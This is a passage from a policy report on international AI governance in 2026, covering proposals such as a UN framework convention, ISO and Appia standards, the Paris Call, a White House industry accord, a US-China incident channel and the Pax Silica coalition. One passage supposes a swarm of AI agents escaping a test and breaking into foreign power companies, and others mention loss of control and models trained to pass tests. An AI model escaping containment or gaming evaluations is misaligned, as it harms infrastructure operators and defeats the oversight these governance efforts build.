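Singapore, which had signed the call, soon suggested a legal form for the global rules. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that countries should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* describes such a convention as a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions for cooperation, like the UN's convention on climate change. States could join before agreeing on particular tests or limits, which makes it easier to bring in rivals but can postpone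 the difficult task of setting them. The climate convention of 1992 contained no binding national limits on emissions, and the first came in a separate protocol five years later.

Balakrishnan wanted the UN to play the central role because it is the only top-level international institution with universal membership, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. A new AI body might set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications, and carry out verification, as the IAEA does. He thought it was too late to halt development, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies. He compared the rules he wanted to traffic lights, which mean the same thing in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore.

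The comparison fits test methods better than it fits limits on what developers may build. Regulators all gain when a test result means the same thing in another country, just as drivers all gain when they agree on what a red light means. But a developer that ignores a limit may get ahead of those that respect it. States therefore have good reason to adopt a shared test method on their own, but would want verification before accepting a shared limit.

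Balakrishnan recognised that countries don't trust each other enough for this. He argued that any lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful role, and suggested starting with science: a shared understanding of what AI can do, comparable tests, and quick ways to report serious incidents across borders. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, justified signing the Norwegian-Finnish call by saying that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework in his UN speech.

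Speakers at the Security Council on 23 September had already asked for some of the same practical measures. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to warn each other about new threats (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Amodei supported common testing standards too. Agreement seems closest on test methods and incident reports, which require governments to give up very little.

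China also prefers a framework centred on the UN. Its foreign ministry said on 15 September that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that it supported the UN playing the main role (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). At the Security Council eight days later, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, condemned "us-versus-them" groupings in technology, which he said hold back smaller nations and risk fragmented standards and incompatible systems (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). In another Council debate, he warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and erecting technological barriers (Sada El-Balad's *الصين*).

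China has an interest in this position, since it is the main target of the chip controls that a coalition would tighten. That doesn't make Fu wrong about fragmentation, just as Amodei's job doesn't make him wrong about chips. But China gives up little by supporting the UN in general terms. Letting outside inspectors into its laboratories would be a better test of its commitment. China didn't sign the Norwegian-Finnish call, and it is setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

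A universal forum can at least bring together companies from rival countries. The guests at a UN Security Council meeting were to include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. A coalition that excluded China would need another way to learn about Chinese models.

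### How an open standard is made

Engineers from rival countries already write technical standards together. Much of this work takes place in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. American and Chinese bodies both take part in their joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). OpenAI also takes part, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

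Suppose members wanted a standard way to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. One member would propose the project, and if enough others agreed, a working group of experts would start drafting the standard. They would define the terms and the procedure, including which tools the model may use, how many attempts the tester gets, and what a novice could have done without the model.

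National bodies then collect comments on the draft from companies, universities and government agencies at home, and the working group has to deal with any objections. The aim is consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group on a matter of substance. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, and formal votes decide whether a draft advances. Anyone may use the published standard, but ISO's standards are less open than the ITU's because ISO charges for most of its texts, while the ITU's are generally free.

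The next step, *conformity assessment*, falls to other bodies, because ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A standard is also voluntary until someone makes it a condition of something else. A legislature can write it into law or give companies that follow it a legal advantage. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

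A buyer can also write the standard into a contract. A hospital might refuse any AI system whose supplier can't show a test report, and an insurer might charge more to cover such a system. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla AI, says that AI systems become more insurable when outsiders can assess them against credible, shared criteria. Through such contracts, a standard can apply to a developer whose government has no interest in it, if the developer wants the customer's business.

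This method has two weaknesses for frontier AI. The first is speed. ISO usually takes about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard, whereas Hassabis expects to update his tests perhaps every quarter. The second is that some tests must stay secret, both because companies could train their models to pass them and because a detailed test for biological weapons might help someone to build one. One solution is to standardise the parts that change more slowly, such as how to run a test and report the result, and let authorised testers hold and update the questions. But outsiders would have to trust those testers more as the secret questions became more important.

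### What existing standards cover

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in 2023 and covers how an organisation manages AI. A company that follows it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and audits its own work, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. The standard suits both a frontier developer and a bank that uses a chatbot. It could help expose a careless company, but a certificate doesn't show that a particular model can't help with a cyberattack or that its developer can shut the model down.

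ITU-T F.748.44 deals more directly with models. This ITU recommendation covers benchmarks for assessing foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, which include frontier systems. Common benchmarks can make results from different countries easier to compare, but they don't establish which results are too dangerous. A model that scores well on general abilities may also behave badly when it works as an agent for several days.

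The Appia Foundation is meant to connect general standards with practical checks. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts many open-source software projects, announced it on 17 June, the same day as the G7 lunch in Évian. Appia's members named at launch include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Arm, Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric and Siemens, but not Anthropic or any Chinese company.

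Appia plans two layers of free public specifications. Requirements and Guidance would explain what a system or organisation should do, and Assessment Enablement would help an assessor check whether it does. Companies would apply only the modules relevant to their part of the supply chain, and evidence could pass from one company to the next. For example, if a developer had shown that its model met a security module, a firm that built medical software on the model could reuse that evidence and test only what it had added. Each company would remain responsible for its own part.

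Appia's launch announcement contains little about frontier risks. Its executive director, Craig Shank, talks about systems that make decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's schools. OpenAI, however, wants Appia to help turn the practices of frontier developers into open specifications. OpenAI has already published a list of what an outside evaluation of a frontier model should disclose, including the exact system tested, the tools it had, the methods and resources testers used to draw out its abilities, and their checks on the results. This could become a useful reporting standard, because without such details a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a safe model or a weak test.

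Appia's specifications could also become formal international standards. Appia belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that has taken other specifications through ISO and IEC. One of these, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an international standard in 2021. But Appia's named founders are companies, so the states that Ryan wants at the centre of the drafting would have to join later.

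### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron brought governments and developers together to commit to common evaluations without waiting for a UN institution. About 50 people took part, some by video. The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Norwegian-Finnish call among the earlier efforts it builds on.

Published lists of signatories differ. Government.nl lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The US government, Google and Meta didn't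 sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

The first of the three commitments is to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, so it addresses frontier risks much more directly than Appia's announcement does. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. The repository might also include testing tools and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The signatories see a role for an existing international network on AI measurement and evaluation in making results comparable across regions.

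Under the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

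Under the third commitment, governments and companies would classify incidents the same way and warn each other early about serious ones. They would also consider whether a special mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments promise confidential whistleblowing channels so that employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) also reports.

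The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks force, and the text largely supports this objection. It sets no shared limits on acceptable risk and no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Developers would support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company argue that it already does enough.

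The French presidency describes the call as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies to an international response, but this doesn't answer CeSIA's objection. The promise to comply with standards under national oversight is a better answer, because it leaves enforcement to governments that already have courts and regulators. Any signatory government could turn the promises into law for models sold in its market. However, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the US government, which has the most direct power over them, has not made any such promise.

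### A specification without an authority

Engineers could fill many of the technical gaps without a treaty. SC 42 and the ITU can write further standards, Appia can publish specifications for frontier testing, and the Paris signatories can agree on a format for results. OpenAI suggests that national testing institutions could form a network, use shared methods and accept each other's evidence. This would spare developers some duplicate tests and give smaller countries better information than most could produce alone.

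But a more complete set of standards wouldn't create the body that Ryan wants. Someone would still have to decide what level of risk makes a model unacceptable, and states disagree about that partly because they expect to gain different things from AI. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter laboratories without their consent, including laboratories that work for governments. Singapore's convention, or the institution that Norway and Finland want UN members to explore, could eventually provide for this, but as of early December 2026 both remain proposals. No international body can yet order a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou to submit a model for testing.

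## A US-led forum open to rivals, and Washington's refusal of binding global rules

OpenAI and the US government each hold a position that fits neither model. OpenAI wants the United States to lead an international forum that China could join. The government rejects any global regulator and relies on American law, voluntary promises from companies and a narrow arrangement with Beijing. The government's refusal matters more than OpenAI's plan because the government has direct power over most of the leading developers, and neither a coalition nor a universal regime can bind them without its help.

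### How OpenAI's proposal took shape

On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump's talks with Xi Jinping in Beijing, Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters in Washington that the United States could use its lead in AI to build a global governance body with China as a member. He thought AI went beyond ordinary trade disputes, and he compared the body to the IAEA, to which China belongs. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) describes one possible first step, which is to connect the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with the safety institutes that other countries are creating. These institutes can compare their methods without a treaty, but CAISI has no power to stop a release, and links with them would not give it that power.

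Sam Altman described the idea in more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July, two weeks after raising it at the G7 lunch. His forum would agree on standards, provide impartial expert analysis of models' capabilities and dangers, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Government representatives would sit on it with independent technical experts. Altman wrote that it could guard against "commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). His precedents were aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA, which began its work while the United States and the Soviet Union were still expanding their nuclear arsenals.

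OpenAI expects much of the content to come from American law. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls the route "reverse federalism". California, New York and Illinois have advanced similar bills on frontier safety, which between them cover published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. If other states copied them, the country would have a national standard in practice. Congress could then write it into federal law, and the United States could promote it abroad as the basis of a global framework. Other governments would join the discussion after Americans had settled most of the text. Ryan objects to something similar in Amodei's coalition.

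In September, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The company said that a fully autonomous version was "not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it unless people could keep control. According to Asianet Newsable, the company feared that research would otherwise move faster than anyone could follow. It also warned that different national rules would fragment evaluations and incident reports.

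A standard for self-improvement would be harder to write than one for biological weapons. Testers can ask a finished model for help with a pathogen, but self-improvement happens inside the company, often long before a release. The standard would have to cover things like how much research a developer hands over to AI, who reviews the results and who can stop the work. Companies guard this information closely, and a government might treat it as a military secret.

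In a September policy statement, OpenAI promised to develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support". It also said it would argue for compatible international ways to decide when development should slow or stop. Agreeing on when to slow or stop goes further than agreeing on how to run a test, because it might require a company to hold back a profitable model.

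### What the forum leaves open

Like a coalition, Altman's forum would be led by the US, and its benefits would depend on obeying the rules. It would also use common tests and could admit rivals, as a universal standard would. Altman would require a government only to take part and follow the rules, while Amodei would also require it to reject AI-powered repression. China could conceivably meet Altman's conditions without changing its political system.

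OpenAI has been less clear about whether it still wants China to join. In May, Lehane named China as a possible member. In July, he wrote of a global approach "built on democratic values" and a "US-led democratic AI stack", meaning chips, models and services from democratic countries. The two statements could be consistent if democracies wrote the rules and China signed up later, but China would then have no part in drafting them.

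It is also unclear what "US-led" means. The United States might only chair the meetings, or it might hold a veto over the standards and over who gets the technology. Altman's precedents don't settle this, because no single country leads any of them. The UN's civil aviation agency answers to a council elected by its member states. A committee of supervisors from fewer than 30 jurisdictions writes the main international rules on bank capital, which take effect only when national authorities adopt them. The IAEA has its own board and inspectors. Washington has a great deal of influence in each arrangement, but other governments can outvote it or decline to follow.

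OpenAI has also not settled who would pay. Serious testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power. If AI companies provided most of the money, as they would for Hassabis's American standards body, foreign governments might doubt that the analysis was impartial. They might doubt it just as much if the US government paid. Membership fees would spread the cost, but states would first have to agree on a formal organisation and on how much each owed.

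The forum's main incentive is its offer of technology, which OpenAI can't guarantee. SiliconANGLE noted in its report on Altman's article that the company had agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners approved by the US government. After Washington's June order on two Anthropic models, countries that followed the forum's rules, like members of Amodei's coalition, would want assurance that they wouldn't be cut off.

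Beijing has reasons to refuse. The Irish Times reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" at the Security Council in September. A forum under American leadership would hardly rest on consensus, even with China in it. China may also want American technology less than Altman hopes. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He also thought that China was probably many years behind in chips, so it might still be interested in an offer of better ones, but the administration is tightening the limits on those.

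### Washington's case against global rules

The US government had rejected global governance of AI well before the UN meetings in September. In February, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control". He argued that a country becomes sovereign in AI by owning and using the best technology available, which he wanted America to supply, and that waiting to build everything at home would be a mistake (Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*).

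Trump gave the same answer to the General Assembly on 22 September. According to passages quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he said the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies could intervene if necessary, but his government would "only encourage" AI. He also mocked warnings that it could "kill us all".

Kratsios was more careful at the Security Council the next day. He supported international dialogue and said the government had already worked with frontier developers on testing, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. But he said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The Indian Express reported that he wanted the Council and similar bodies to share good practice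 so that each country could build its own expertise.

The administration's first reason for refusing binding global rules is the American lead. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot". The refusal also has a practical basis, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether a rival is secretly training a dangerous model. A country that kept a binding limit could therefore lose its lead to one that broke it. Amodei shares this worry.

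Distrust of global bodies also has some basis in experience. A UN group of government experts on cyber security first met in 2004 and took a decade to establish that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 it produced 11 voluntary norms, and the permanent UN body that now handles the subject still can't bind anyone. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article that favours international rules, tells this history and concedes that a process this slow can't keep up with AI. National legislatures can act faster, and voters can remove their members. Because most of the leading developers are American, an act of Congress could bind them years before a treaty could.

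Faith in industry is the hardest of the three to defend, but it has some basis. Developers know their models better than any regulator, and they sometimes delay a release without being ordered to. On 28 September, OpenAI said it was delaying its Astra 6.1 model because it fell short of the company's safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

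These reasons make a good case for starting with national law, but they do little to justify leaving matters to the companies, as the administration has tended to do. Kratsios told the Council that Americans' elected representatives would "legislate and regulate" on their behalf, but in November Trump said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Kratsios's advice that other countries also regulate for themselves doesn't help them much when the model is American, as it was in the Australian database case.

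Kratsios also said that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". That is a fair warning to a UN body with no testers of its own, but it is also an argument for letting outside experts examine frontier models, which supporters of common standards want.

### The White House accord

A week after his UN speech, Trump put his preferred method into writing. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page text, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists four measures that each company promised to adopt:

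- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they do all of this, outsiders will learn more about what happens during training than they could from a test just before release. The focus on training also suits the danger of recursive self-improvement, which arises before there is a product to test.

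The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement. It doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply, so a company could hire a lenient firm and agree on an easy test. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), he suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. Elon Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was at least better than grading only their own.

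The signatories left room for binding rules, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry, and Amodei said after signing that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". A published international standard could specify what auditors should check, which the accord leaves open, and the companies could adopt one without the government's permission. But for now the accord lets six American companies write their own standards, and neither foreign governments nor Chinese developers have a part in it.

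### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

Although Trump won't accept a global regulator, he has been willing to deal with China directly. On 26 September, at the end of Xi's three-day visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

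The channel is meant to stop an accident from turning into a security crisis. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese power companies, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and might help Chinese engineers stop the agents. Neither government would have to open a laboratory to outsiders or accept a limit on its models, which helps explain why two rivals could agree to the channel. But a warning works only if the other side believes it, and a government that had lost control of an AI system might be slow to admit it.

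The mechanism was still not operating in mid-November. According to VOA (2026), people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that communication depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Before the next summit, Bessent said that the two sides would work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Sharing test methods would have brought them closer to a common standard.

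Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but reached few verifiable agreements on AI. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

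No written statement after the talks included that understanding (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The two governments have not explained how they would monitor it or what counts as a major operation (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against safety risks and always keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). This is consistent with Bessent's version but commits China to less.

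The two countries continued to compete over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between this and the military understanding, and there need not be one, because rivals can agree to avoid an accidental war while each tries to stay ahead. Sharing test methods will be harder, because a test that finds a model's dangerous abilities also shows how advanced it is. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

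### The consent that both models need

By late November, the administration had changed its tone but not its position on global rules. On 29 September, Trump promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Seven weeks later, he favoured minimal guardrails with China, but during the same trip he told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

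His refusal affects the two models differently. Washington already does part of what Amodei wants from a coalition by restricting chip exports to China and leading Pax Silica, a group of partner countries that protects AI supply chains. Amodei's plan would leave each member in charge of its own laws, so it doesn't require the global regulator that Kratsios rejects. It does require the United States to impose binding safety tests on American developers, but Trump has offered a voluntary accord instead. Without those tests, a coalition could still control exports, but the United States would be asking allies to adopt rules it had not adopted itself.

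A universal standard can get further without Washington as long as it remains voluntary. American engineers can help write it, and OpenAI or Microsoft can follow it because customers ask them to. An international body would need American consent to inspect a laboratory against the developer's wishes or restrict a model. Trump and Kratsios have ruled out that kind of authority.

Trump has two years left in office, and a later president or Congress could decide differently. Until then, governments that want either model are limited to what Washington will accept: controls on its rivals' chip supply, voluntary tests for US companies, and direct talks with Beijing.

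## Who may join, and what members gain and can lose

Amodei expects his coalition to grow because joining will become more attractive over time and staying out less so. Economists have studied such incentives since the 1960s, and their work supports his expectation for countries that need what the coalition offers. It gives less reason to expect that a country able to build its own frontier models, which in practice means China, would join.

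### The economics of clubs

James Buchanan founded the theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). It covers goods that lie between bread, which only one person can eat, and national defence, which protects everyone in a country. Many people can share a swimming pool, for example, and a fence keeps out anyone who hasn't paid. Each new member lowers the cost for the others but makes the pool more crowded, so at some point the existing members do better by admitting nobody else.

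If a country with large data centres joined an AI coalition, it would compete with other members for advanced chips, because TSMC can make only so many a year. But any number of members can use the same test method, and incident reports become more useful as more countries send them. Members might therefore want a small club for chips and a large one for safety, which is a reason against Amodei's proposal to put both into one agreement.

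In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett examined when countries will stay in a treaty that no world government can enforce. He called a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A clean air treaty is hard to keep stable because countries that stay out still breathe the air that members pay to clean. In his model, a treaty could keep many members only if it improved little on what they would have done anyway, and only a handful stayed in when cooperation could have achieved a great deal. Protection from runaway AI agents has the same problem, since a safer American model also protects countries that promised nothing.

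In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would charge at least a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from every country outside it. In his simulations of 15 regions, no lasting club formed without the tariff, but fairly low tariffs could sustain a large one. Members became harder to keep as the carbon price rose. In an AI coalition, denying outsiders chips and models would correspond to the tariff, and strict limits on what developers may build would correspond to a high carbon price. A coalition with stricter limits would therefore have to make outsiders lose more by staying out.

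These ideas reduce to a simple rule. A state joins when

value of access + penalty for staying out > cost of compliance.

Access counts only if the state couldn't get the same thing outside the club. The penalty is any further harm members do to outsiders, such as refusing to sell them chips. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Invented values | State without frontier AI | State with its own frontier AI |
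|---|---|---|
| Value of access | 10 | 3 |
| Penalty for staying out | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of compliance | 4 | 20 |
| Net gain from joining | +9 | −11 |

The state without frontier AI gains a lot from foreign models, and it gives up little by complying because it has no frontier developer to restrain. The other state already has good models, so it gains less from foreign ones. Chip controls hurt it more because its AI industry needs chips, but it would also have to give up much more to comply. It might have to let foreign testers into its laboratories, hold back a model that its army wants, or stop using AI to watch its citizens.

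To bring in the second state, members would have to raise the penalty from 6 to more than 17 or cut the cost from 20 to less than 9. A higher penalty may not last, because a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. Cutting the cost means asking for less, as the incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September does.

The table leaves out the value of safety, because each state would enjoy most of the safety that other members provide whether or not it joined. But a state with frontier AI is also a source of danger, so its absence leaves members less safe than the absence of ten countries that only buy models. A coalition could therefore gain many members without making anyone much safer. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which would lead the coalition but has so far refused to accept binding tests for its own companies.

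### Pax Silica

The closest thing to a US-led coalition today is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven founders: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 the group had 25 signatories, and The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* counted 26 in late November.

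Pax Silica's partners cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. They don't test models or limit what developers may release. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said at a summit in June that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Pax Silica resembles the supply-chain part of Amodei's plan but lacks the plan's safety rules and limits on repression.

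Ten of the partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure ranges from ports and power supplies to the digital platforms that manage shipping. Five proposed working groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. In the text that Tulsa Today reprinted, the signatories call themselves "aligned partners" and never mention democracy.

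Two democracy ratings show why they might avoid the word. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index for 2024 classes Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom as full democracies, India, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as "flawed democracies", and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as authoritarian regimes. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, also classes India and Singapore as electoral autocracies. By V-Dem's measure, four of the ten signatories are on the autocratic side of the line Amodei draws.

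Supply-chain usefulness explains the list better. Japan makes chipmaking equipment, South Korea makes memory chips, and Singapore is a hub for computing in Southeast Asia. When Norway was about to join, Helberg said that its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, and its mineral reserves were important (Banjo, 2026, *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group*). He did not cite Norway's democracy, although the Economist's index ranks it first. The Norwegian government gave similar reasons for joining in *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, citing value creation and economic security.

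A member needs both something the supply chain lacks and a willingness to side with Washington on technology. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to The Standard, and no country would be more useful to an AI supply chain. The State Department said when it launched the group that it did not mean to isolate any one country, VOA reported, but nobody has suggested inviting China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has taken part only as an observer, presumably because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

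### Europe's hesitation

In March, the European Union's member states refused to let the European Commission open talks on joining Pax Silica, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026). Helberg was touring Europe at the time and described laws such as the EU's AI Act as innovation killers. The Commission nevertheless signed the original Pax Silica declaration in June. It expected better coordination with trusted partners and new opportunities for European business, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

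France was among the most vocal sceptics of Pax Silica and described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe". *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) repeats this from a Euronews report, along with the Commission's reply that the declaration isn't legally binding. The European doubts were real, though Tao's newspaper, the Chinese state-run Global Times, has an obvious interest in reporting them.

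In November, before the San Francisco signing, EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to the risk of losing their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The final text addresses the objection to "superintelligence" with a footnote explaining that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence. Anews reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign a week after the others. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted only nine partners of the United States, and the four had apparently not signed by early December.

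European governments' caution makes sense. The declaration would help them share information about weak points in the supply chain, but it doesn't promise them any chips, data centres or investment. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* warns that if Washington later decides what the broad definitions cover, Europe may have to coordinate restrictions without being guaranteed access in return.

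Congress is folding one such restriction, the MATCH Act, into the annual defence bill. The act is one of the export-control bills that Amodei supports, and it would further limit what the Dutch company ASML may sell to Chinese customers, including servicing for machines they already own. The Dutch and French governments strongly oppose it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The Netherlands would lose sales if the coalition denied machines to China, but most members would lose nothing because they don't make any.

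The money behind Pax Silica is also uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A second project would use cryptography and AI to check cargo, starting in Panama, so that trusted shipments could pass faster. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing put total funding at $0. The discrepancy may be clerical, but so far members have been promised more than they have received.

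Pax Silica offers members a little access, threatens almost no penalty and requires almost nothing of them. Barrett's model would predict that a treaty that changes little can grow quickly, so Pax Silica's growth from seven members to 26 in a year is weak evidence that countries would join a coalition that required much more.

### Who belongs to what

The table compares Pax Silica with the Norwegian-Finnish call, the Paris Call and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The figure for the Norwegian-Finnish call comes from Stanciuc, and the current membership of the Chinese organisation comes from The Standard.

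| Group | Members or signatories | US | China | What they agree to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration (December 2025) | 26, from Japan and Germany to Kazakhstan and Panama | Yes | No | Cooperate on AI supply chains |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | 10 of the Pax Silica partners | Yes | No | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure together |
| Norwegian-Finnish call (September 2026) | 21 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Support testing, common standards and talks on an international institution |
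| Paris Call (November 2026) | 9 governments and 9 companies on the Dutch government's list | No | No | Develop common evaluations and report incidents |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 37 countries, mostly in the Global South, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | No | Yes | Cooperate on AI through a body based in Shanghai |

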